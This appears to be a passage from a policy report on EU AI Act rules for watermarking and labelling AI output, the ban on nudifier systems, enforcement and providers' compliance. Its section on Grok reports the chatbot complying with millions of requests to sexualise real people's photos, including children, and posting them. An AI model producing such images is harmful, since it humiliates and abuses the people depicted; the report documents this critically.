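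Detectors will also flag some text that people wrote without AI. Research papers usually report how many marked texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If a university checked 20,000 essays written without AI, that rate would produce about 200 false alarms. A rate of 1 in 430 would still produce about 47. According to the European Commission's study, a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. At that rate, probably none of the 20,000 essays would be flagged.

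But a stricter detector misses more marked text. In the one-round example, a detector set to one false alarm in a million would recognise only about 1 in 40 marked passages of 200 tokens. To catch half, it would need passages of about 565 tokens. The 30 rounds of the real system should improve on these figures, but a provider must still choose between missing marked texts and accusing innocent writers. Dathathri and colleagues suggest letting the detector give no verdict when the score is unclear.

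Someone accused because of a watermark may be unable to check the result. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media and educational bodies, and to selected companies that must check their own output. It plans to widen access, but individual students are not on the list. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detectors. Until students can run the test themselves, a university that relies on it should at least tell them the score, the length of the passage and the false alarm rate, and look at their notes and earlier drafts before deciding who wrote the essay.

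## What marking does and does not do about deepfakes

A mark can show that a picture, recording or video came from an AI system. This helps against deepfakes meant to deceive, such as a politician's faked confession, but only if somebody checks the file. It does much less for a person whose photo has been turned into a fake nude, because the picture humiliates them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Of all deepfakes, sexual ones troubled EU lawmakers most in early 2026, so the Omnibus also bans certain AI systems that make them. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day the extra time for marking ran out.

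### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked it to alter photographs of real people, for example by putting them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok made the edits and posted the results on X.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days. It estimated conservatively that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualised (The Decoder,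 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, and CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of them showed children.

CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. Both counts support the conclusion that Grok made millions of sexualised images, but the figure for children is less precise. Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X, so the estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on roughly 100 images. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes in judging age.

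"Sexualised" is also broader than "illegal". An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily noted that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. She treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one of CCDH's examples, a schoolgirl's selfie that somebody had Grok turn into a picture of her in a bikini. That picture is plainly abusive, but it may fall outside the legal definition.

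X said on 9 January that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but The Star reported that people without a subscription could still use Grok to undress others. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that these risks "seem to have materialised".

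### What lawmakers and critics said

The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, and did not include a ban on nudifiers. Spain proposed one in the Council early in 2026. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the Omnibus, according to comments the Council collected from governments. Both the Council and the Parliament included a ban in their March positions.

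McNamara, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, said in March that citizens expected the ban on nudifiers. In June he said that nudifiers affect "real people, overwhelmingly women", and that their purpose is to humiliate and degrade. Kokalari, his co-lead, told the Parliament that the law would also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither cited a faked election recording or a case of fraud in the statements that the Parliament released with the March committee vote and the June plenary vote. The Parliament's March recital justifying the ban deals only with sexual and intimate images.

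Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the focus on Grok is too narrow. He quotes a question posted on X about whether readers have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. He writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem, and he wants the Commission to do more.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The question is relevant to X, which already had duties under the DSA when Grok began generating fake undressed images of people. It is less relevant to the maker of a small nudifier app, because the DSA's rules on systemic risk apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

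### Marking, labelling and the ban

The AI Act now has three rules that can apply to a deepfake.

| Rule | Who must act | What the rule requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, Article 50(2) | Provider | Make the output detectable by software as AI-generated or manipulated | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Labelling, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Tell people openly that a deepfake came from AI | 2 August 2026 |
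| Ban, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Provider and deployer | Do not supply certain systems that make intimate material without consent or child sexual abuse material, and do not use any system to make it | 2 December 2026 |

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that an image, recording or video "constituting a deep fake" has been artificially generated or manipulated. An obvious cartoon of a minister needs no label because it does not falsely appear authentic, and so is not a deepfake.

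The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply where the law authorises their use for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Makers of "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works must still disclose that the work contains AI-made or AI-altered content, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes the idea behind labelling as a right to know that a machine made something that could pass for real. The ban in point (ba) has a different basis and applies whether or not the material fools anyone. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Material counts as realistic if the person's face,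 voice or body appears credible, even if the setting is absurd or the body is not really theirs. The ban therefore still covers a nude deepfake with a large "made with AI" label.

Point (bb) deals with child sexual abuse material, as defined in an older EU directive. Consent is irrelevant, but police may generate such material for an investigation if national law allows it, and developers may test whether their safeguards work.

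The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to make the prohibited material. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who gets an intimate image by accident does not break it, and neither does a company that uses a badly protected generator to design furniture.

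### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate"

The Parliament and the Council each drafted a ban in March, and the final text is closer to the Council's. The negotiators' working document of 8 May shows how the wording changed.

| | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that alter, manipulate or generate the material | Those "capable of" generating, manipulating or reproducing it | Those that generate or manipulate it |
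| Material | Images and video | Images, video, audio and similar | Images, video, audio and similar |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not mentioned separately | Separate ban | Separate ban |
| Consent | Consent | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit | The same as the Council's |
| Safeguards | "Effective safety measures" exempt the provider or deployer | "Effective" measures that reliably prevent the material | "Reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent it |

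The Parliament's version was a broad ban that exempted any provider or deployer that had effective measures to prevent such images and to keep preventing misuse after launch. Neither the article nor its recital specified how well a measure had to work to count as effective. On a strict reading, a filter could count as ineffective if even one user got around it.

The final version is more precise, and in one respect stricter. It bans any system intended to make intimate material, whatever filters the system has, unless the person shown has consented. Recital 12 of the Omnibus adds that such a system needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A tick-box for users to declare that they have permission would hardly be enough, since someone who wanted to make a fake nude image of a colleague could tick it too.

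For general-purpose generators, "reasonable" gives the provider more room than "effective". Under the recital, measures qualify if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Examples include removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to get round these measures and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. One determined user getting past the measures would therefore not prove a breach, but failing to close the loophole after a report might.

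The change probably matters little for a service like Grok. Its users needed only a simple written request, and they made such requests on a huge scale. If that happened now with images showing intimate parts, xAI would struggle to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The gentler wording matters more to companies that publish their software for others to run, since they cannot watch what users do or fix every copy. Under the recital, the corrections expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, with open-source releases given as an example.

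### Bikini pictures

Many of the images that caused the outcry in January may fall outside the ban. The intimate parts listed in the Omnibus include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban expressly excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that show none of these parts and no sexually explicit activity.

An ordinary bikini covers the listed parts. Engadget reported that one of the Grok images showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. Most people would understand the sexual meaning, but a court would have to decide whether the picture depicts a sexually explicit activity. Another image showed young girls in "micro bikinis", which might expose enough to fall under the ban. CCDH's published totals do not separate bikinis from nudity, so the share of the 3 million images that the ban would have covered is unknown.

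The lawmakers set this limit because a clothes shop may want to show customers how swimwear would look on them, and the recital mentions such try-on applications. The shop's app and the January pictures differ mainly in who asked for the image and why, but the ban's definition includes neither factor. The woman in a bikini picture would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or her right to her own image, which the Omnibus does not change.

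### The four months from August to December

From 2 August to 2 December 2026, deployers had to label deepfakes, but providers of older generators did not yet have to mark them. Suppose an advertising agency used a generator from 2024 to make a realistic video of a famous footballer praising a car. The agency had to tell viewers that the video was AI-made. If it did not, a journalist checking the video might have had no mark to find, and the footballer would have had to prove some other way that it was fake.

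The provider's duty to mark and the deployer's duty to label support each other, because a mark can reveal a missing label. For those four months, labelling an older generator's output depended largely on the deployer's honesty, and a deployer who left off the label was less likely to be caught than now. The gap was smaller in practice than the law allowed, because some large providers had already begun marking images.

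The AI Act's ban on nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. A nudifier launched in the EU that September was a new system, so the Act required it to mark its pictures as AI-generated but did not yet forbid it to make them. Older nudifiers did not yet have to mark their pictures. Other laws, including criminal law, could still apply to both. The ban covers old and new nudifiers alike, and Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for marking expired on the day the ban began.

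The ban and the marking rule share a date but impose separate requirements. A nudifier's maker cannot comply with the ban by adding a watermark, and a company that blocks every nude image must still mark the other images its system generates, such as landscapes.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels seem to reduce belief in a fake, but they do not remove its influence. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even those who said they believed the warning.

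The samples were small, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the way they framed the task might explain part of the result. Participants asked about guilt right after watching a confession may assume that the video is supposed to matter. Even so, the warning had a better chance of working in the experiments than it usually has online, because it was explicit and came before the video, whereas a social media user may scroll past a small notice.

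Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines as false.

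This evidence is about text, and a realistic video may be harder to discount. But it fits Article 50(4), under which a label shows how the content was made but not whether its message is true. Viewers seem to treat the label as a mild general warning. That is unfair to a charity that uses an AI picture to illustrate a real flood, and too weak for a deepfake of a confession that never happened.

Labelling only some of the fakes creates a further risk. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. If AI labels work the same way, each honest label could make unlabelled deepfakes slightly more convincing. They may not, because a fact-checker's warning is a stronger message than a note about AI. The concern is still reasonable, because the people most intent on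 deceiving viewers are the least likely to add a label.

### A nude fake of a classmate

Suppose a 16-year-old boy uses an app to make a nude picture of a girl in his class and sends it to his friends. The app's provider has broken the ban if the app is designed to undress people, or if it is an ordinary photo editor that reliably produces such pictures on request and has no adequate safeguards.

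The AI Act probably places no duty on the boy. As a private individual he is not a deployer, so he does not have to label the picture. The ban on use also refers to what "the deployer" does, which suggests that it excludes him too.

Criminal law fills most of this gap. The girl is under 18, so a realistic sexual image of her can count as child sexual abuse material. For adult victims, a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing certain sexual deepfakes without consent. It would not cover a deepfake that its maker never shares. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

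A mark could help the girl by proving to a teacher or a future employer that the picture is not a real photograph. But her classmates probably know that already, and the boy may have told them himself. A mark would not undo the humiliation or stop them from passing the picture round. Safeguards in the app would have helped her far more, because blocking the request would have prevented all of this.

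### A fake recording of a candidate

Two days before an election, someone could circulate a voice-cloned recording in which a candidate for mayor seems to admit to buying votes. The ban would not apply, because the recording contains nothing intimate, and the AI Act has no general prohibition on political deepfakes.

If a rival's campaign team made the recording, the team is a deployer and must label it. An unpaid supporter who made it at home has no such duty. In both cases, the provider of the voice-cloning tool must mark the recording, so a radio station could run it through the provider's detector and learn within minutes that it is artificial. Marking works here as its supporters hope, because the harm depends on listeners believing that the candidate said the words.

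Marking works only if the recording still carries a mark and the station tries the right detector. If the detector finds nothing, the rival campaign might present that as proof that the recording is real.

A prompt result would not repair all the damage either. The candidate is in much the same position as the people in Clark and Lewandowsky's videos, who also seemed to confess to something they had not done. Some voters may still hold the words against the candidate after learning that the voice was synthetic. The candidate might get further by suing or by asking the platforms to remove the recording, depending on the country's election and defamation laws.

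### A satirical video

If a television comedian uses AI to make a realistic video of a prime minister singing about taxes in the bath, with water covering every body part that the ban lists, the generator's provider must mark the video. The comedian's production company, as a deployer, must disclose the use of AI, but it could probably do so in the credits or a discreet caption because the sketch is evidently satirical.

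If a viewer cuts out ten seconds of the programme and posts them, the clip loses the studio audience and the credits, so it may look like leaked footage. The viewer, as a private person, doesn't have to label it. The provider's watermark may still be in the clip, and a newsroom could use it to clear up the confusion. Here the watermark is more useful than the original label, a caption at the end of the programme, because it is embedded in the pictures.

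If the comedian's video realistically showed the prime minister naked through clear bathwater, it would require the prime minister's consent, however political the joke, because the ban has no exception for satire. The Council's March draft mentioned satirical works among the content it did not affect, but only those that did not realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The final recital drops the word "satirical" and protects non-realistic artistic nudes. A crude cartoon of the naked prime minister would still be lawful under the AI Act.

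### A picture from a private model

Someone could download a free image model, run it on a home computer and make a realistic picture of a local shopkeeper shaking hands with a known criminal. The company that released only the model does not have to mark or label the picture, and the person who made it most likely does not either. The picture could therefore reach a neighbourhood chat group unmarked and unlabelled without anyone breaking Article 50.

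If the same person makes a nude picture of the shopkeeper, the ban may not help much. Like the marking rule, it applies to AI systems, not to models on their own. The provider of a ready-to-use program, even a free one, must have reasonable safeguards, unless a user would need to make significant technical changes to get the prohibited material.

Someone who retrains a model specifically to undress people in images and offers it as a finished program would be supplying a system intended for that purpose. This makes them a natural target for the ban, but they may be anonymous or live outside the EU. People who make such images at home remain mostly a matter for criminal law and civil claims.

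This is the hardest case for marking, because the people who most want to avoid a mark can choose software that doesn't add one. Marking still covers the large commercial services, and the Grok episode shows how much abuse can come from a convenient tool already available to millions of people.

### What a mark adds for platforms and investigators

A platform can scan uploads for marks automatically, and investigators can use a mark to find out which company's system made a file. Both uses help, but the Grok images show their limits. If Grok had marked everything it made in those 11 days, all 4.6 million images would have carried the same kind of mark, including the 35 percent that CCDH did not class as sexualised. X could not have used the mark to identify the sexualised images. X also did not need a mark to know where the images came from, since Grok had posted them.

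On another network, an AI mark on a nude picture could support a victim's complaint by giving the moderator good reason to believe the picture is fake. But only the person shown can say whether they consented, and a platform should take down an intimate picture shared without consent whether it is real or fake, so the mark will often make no difference to the decision.

Marks are more useful for tracing a picture. If a detector shows that a particular company's system made it, the police know which company to ask for account records. The mark itself should not identify the user. Researchers could also use marks to estimate how much AI-made sexual material circulates on a platform, if they can access the posts. Marsh says X prevented that access.

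The strongest objection to relying on marks is that some deepfakes do harm without deceiving anyone. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives some of the clearest examples. Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an American immigration agent had killed, and complied with a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. These pictures were cruel even though nobody needed a detector to know they were false. The Omnibus reflects this by calling non-consensual intimate material sexual violence and abuse without requiring that viewers believe it is real.

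Marking can work against a victim. If an unmarked app made the fake, a blackmailer could run it through several detectors and show the victim's family that none found anything. The result would prove little, but a frightened family might not know that.

Fraud is a better test of marking, because a scam works only if people believe it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of such adverts and billions of views in the EU. Some of the adverts used AI-made or AI-altered content in which public figures seemed to have profited from an investment.

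A professional scammer who makes such a video is a deployer and must label it, but a label would ruin the scam. A provider's mark depends less on the scammer's cooperation. Meta could check adverts for marks before showing them and send marked adverts that feature a celebrity to a human reviewer. A mark alone could not justify rejecting an advert, since many honest businesses use AI pictures in theirs. The Commission's suggestions to Meta include verifying who is behind each advert, making scams easier to report and exchanging warnings with banks. These measures would also catch a scammer who uses an unmarked generator or no AI at all.

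## Enforcement and what providers had done by the deadline

The AI Office supervises the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. National authorities supervise most other providers, such as small companies that build apps on another firm's model. Both can act against a provider that fails to mark its output, and the fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. By the deadline of 2 December 2026, many of the largest American and European developers had signed the Code of Practice, and Anthropic listed a text watermark for every Claude model in its published table. For several other companies, signing the code is the main public evidence that they mark their older systems.

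### Who supervises whom

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive charge of a system if the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also has exclusive charge of any system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The DSA gives that status to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so ChatGPT now qualifies on both grounds.

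| System | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | AI Office | Anthropic makes both the chatbot and its model |
| Grok on X | AI Office | Grok is part of a very large platform |
| A start-up's greeting-card app that uses a large laboratory's image model | National authority | Different companies make the app and the model |
| A talking toy bear | National authority | EU product safety law covers toys |
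| A text generator that an EU institution built for its staff | European Data Protection Supervisor | The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions |

A national authority would still supervise the toy bear even if its maker had also developed the model. National authorities would also supervise systems used in critical infrastructure or the courts, and some that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Most of these systems generate little content for the public, so the exceptions matter less for marking than for the high-risk rules.

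The European Commission calls the AI Office's role in enforcing Article 50 limited and expects national authorities to do most of the work. National authorities do oversee most of the companies, but the AI Office probably oversees more of the generated images and text, because a few services that run on their own models produce so much of them.

A single advert can involve two authorities. If a travel agency uses ChatGPT to make a lifelike picture and publishes it without a label, a national authority would deal with the missing label. The AI Office would step in if the picture also lacked a mark. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

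The Commission, which includes the AI Office, is already investigating X over Grok under the DSA. But recital 32 of the Omnibus lets officials use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the DSA team learned from X's documents that Grok's pictures carried no mark, and X did not agree to let the AI Office use that information, the AI Office would have to establish this itself, for instance by generating some pictures and asking for the detector.

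It is unclear how many national authorities could have handled a marking case by December, since several countries were slow to set theirs up. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* warned that its success would also depend on member states designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, governments were still comparing their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting on 18 November.

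Even an authority that formally exists may have nobody who can test a watermark. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* lists strong powers, including remote monitoring and access to a provider's documents, data sets and source code. An official can use free software to check a picture for signed metadata, but judging whether a text watermark is robust takes a specialist.

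The AI Office is small too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in its AI safety unit in September. Those units mainly examine the most capable models, so neither figure shows how many people work on marking. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but only within what the EU's budget procedure provides.

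### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose a fact-checker makes 50 pictures with a new image generator, which a large company runs on its own general-purpose model. None of the files has signed metadata, and the company offers no detector.

The fact-checker can complain to the AI Office online through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints in any official EU language from people and organisations. Complainants must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. An employee of the company who wanted to stay anonymous could use a separate whistleblower tool. If the complaint belongs elsewhere, the AI Office will tell the fact-checker and may, with the fact-checker's consent, forward it to a national authority. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering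 Google and Meta systems* describes another channel, but it covers only breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, so it can't be used to report missing marks.

A national authority that suspects the company can also ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for answering the fact-checker.

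The AI Office can request information before it formally opens a case. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a request made by formal decision. The AI Office can also order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and keep documents. It can search the company's premises in the EU and bring in outside experts. In this case, the most useful evidence would probably be the company's own test results, which should show how often its detector finds its marks.

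If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation, and it must notify the company. The company may then offer to settle, for example by adding signed metadata within one month and a watermark within three. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied misleading information.

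If there is no settlement, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and the remedies it is considering. The company has a right to defend itself and to see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The final decision can set a period for compliance and impose a fine. The AI Office must publish the decision and name the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

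The AI Office has five years to use these powers, counted from the day a continuing breach ends, so the dispute about old products with new models still matters. If a provider replaced its chatbot's model in September 2026 and left the text unmarked until 2 December because it wrongly believed it had extra time, it could still face a case in late 2031.

National authorities follow their own countries' procedures and penalty rules, which may include warnings as well as fines. Authorities in Lisbon and Vienna could therefore handle a case against the greeting-card app quite differently.

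### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for breaching the marking rule is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for supplying or using a banned nudifier is €35 million or 7 percent. Large companies face the higher of the two figures, and small and medium-sized companies face the lower. Jarovsky points out that small mid-caps, the firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business, face the lower figure for breaching the marking rule but not for breaching the ban.

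A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for unmarked output, because that is 3% of its turnover and more than €15 million. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller firms.

| Company | Turnover | Maximum for marking | Maximum for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €6 million | €180,000 | €420,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €35 million |
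| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €140 million |

These are maximums, and an actual fine has to be proportionate to the breach. The AI Office can also fine companies it supervises for each day they ignore a decision, up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover. For the company with €2 billion in turnover, that is about €274,000 a day, or another €60 million after roughly seven months. The AI Office can also charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of investigating it.

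The lower cap protects start-ups from ruin, but it also limits the fines for small firms that do a great deal of harm. A nudifier app maker with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €14,000 under the AI Act. An order to withdraw the app or its removal from app stores would hurt the maker more. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the Commission has already used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services.

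### What signing the Code changes in an inquiry

A company's signature on the Code of Practice changes what investigators check, though it does not prove compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, written before the Code existed, stated that for signatories the Commission would focus on checking whether they followed it. Investigators can go through the Code's measures and ask whether the files carry both marks, whether the detector reads them and what the company's tests found.

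A company that has not signed must show that its own method is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as feasible, and can expect more questions.

For example, suppose two image generators use a watermark but no metadata, and only one of their providers has signed the Code. The signatory has departed from the Code and would have to prove to the authorities that its watermark performs at least as well as a watermark and metadata together. The other provider may argue from the start that a watermark is enough, but in practice it would have to show the same thing, and without recognised benchmarks its tests may not persuade anyone.

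An authority can fine a signatory for failing to meet Article 50(2), but not simply for breaking the Code, which is voluntary. If a company offers commitments during an investigation, however, the AI Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them.

### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, around half of which were small, new companies. By 18 November the total was 266, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

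Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section, as did Black Forest Labs, the Canadian developer Cohere, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. The list of signatories does not include xAI, Amazon, Midjourney, Stability AI, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The 103 signatures are weak evidence of how many generators mark their output, because companies that only supply models or marking tools may also sign the provider section. Its signatories include the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. A missing signature is equally weak evidence that a company does not mark its output. TikTok and Nvidia offer public detection tools, and Adobe's Photoshop supports C2PA, but none of the three companies is on the list of signatories.

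### What the large providers had done

**Anthropic** has published the most detailed account. In August it promised to mark the output of models launched on or after 2 August and to add marks to older models later, but it gave no date for the older ones (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). By 3 December, the day after the deadline, its table covered 19 old and new models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and listed a text watermark and signed metadata for all 19.

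On six of the older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may not work reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, because the watermark depends on that randomness. Changing a single setting may be enough to weaken it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote in August that users could not turn the watermark off, but it was referring to the newer models.

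The more serious doubt about Anthropic's compliance concerns detection. Anyone can check a file's metadata with Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker, but the text detector is still open only to approved organisations. Anthropic considers this consistent with the Code, although the Commission, in its guidelines, expects members of the public to use detectors as well. Search Engine Journal reports that Alex Cui, a co-founder of GPTZero, which sells a rival detection method, has pointed out that a public detector would also help people remove the watermark.

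**Google** needed the extra time least, since it was already watermarking Gemini's text by 2024 and had SynthID for other media too. In May 2026 it added SynthID checks to its search engine.

**OpenAI** moved later, especially on text. In 2024 it dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30 percent of users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it did so, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI was marking images and audio by the end of July 2026, but news of its text watermark for the EU came only in October. Developers who use its models through the API could opt in, Southern reported.

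That opt-in leaves thousands of other companies to decide whether to watermark their output. If a business builds a chatbot under its own brand on OpenAI's model and neither switches the watermark on nor adds its own mark, the business is very likely the one in breach. It would answer to a national authority, while OpenAI answers to the AI Office. Anthropic marks everything at the model level, so its customers avoid this mistake.

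Meta's detector did badly on cropped pictures in the Reuters test in July, but Article 50 did not yet apply to anyone, so the result was not evidence of a breach. If Muse Image was already on the EU market that month, Meta had until 2 December to fix the problem, and the same result now would be much more damaging.

**Microsoft and Mistral** have signed, which is the firmest public evidence about either company. According to Uuk, Anthropic wrote in August that other signatories would introduce text watermarks. This was a competitor's prediction and does not show whether Microsoft's Copilot or Mistral's chatbot was watermarking text in December. Text from Claude models used through Microsoft's cloud service does carry Claude's watermark, because Anthropic builds it into the models.

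xAI has not signed, so it must justify whatever marking method it uses for Grok. The DSA investigation into X does not concern marking, so a finding against X would not settle whether Grok complies with Article 50(2).

Among makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Stability AI did not. Stability AI's absence from the list isn't evidence about the many apps that other firms have built on its models, because those firms are the apps' providers. But if DeepSeek offers its chatbot to people in the EU, it must mark the chatbot's text, as its American rivals must, and the AI Office would supervise it.

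Some of this progress may be due as much to California law as to EU law. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the California AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. A company that began marking images in August could have been complying with either law, but one that began marking text was most likely responding to the EU law.

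### What independent tests have measured

Almost everything known about how providers were marking AI content on 2 December comes from the companies themselves. The best earlier baseline is a 2025 study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found that only 38 percent marked their pictures adequately. The rule did not yet apply, so the other 62 percent were not breaking the law. The study counted each generator once, regardless of how many people used it, so the share of all AI pictures with an adequate mark could have been much higher or lower.

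Indicator's 2026 tests measured detection, while the 2025 study measured marking. A generator that marked its pictures could pass the 2025 study but fail Indicator's test because nobody outside the company could read the mark. Article 50(2) requires both marking and detectability, so the number of fully compliant generators may well be smaller than either study suggests.

A useful new audit would recheck the same 50 generators and record whether each one was on the EU market before 2 August, whether its files carry both kinds of mark, and whether a member of the public can detect the marks. Many image apps run on a small number of models, so a few decisions by model makers could have raised the 38 percent considerably. Text is harder to audit because an outsider needs the provider's detector to find the watermark.

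### Inquiries in November and December

No investigation into missing marks had become public by 5 December. The Commission inquiries reported in the weeks around the deadline dealt with other subjects. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents involving their models, Uuk reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work.

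No enforcement had been announced three days after the deadline, but that is too little time to conclude much about older systems. Providers of newer systems had to comply from launch, and the first of those systems had been on the market for up to four months. An authority could have begun asking about them in August, and may have done so without announcing it. The AI Office must publish decisions that impose fines or accept commitments, but not its early requests for information.

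Some politicians and campaigners already thought enforcement of the AI Act was too weak. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that it was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. In November, The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders about the rules for the most powerful models, arguing that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to verify them. Marking has the same weakness, but it is easier to fix because an official can generate a few hundred pictures, crop and compress them, and run them through the company's own detector in an afternoon.
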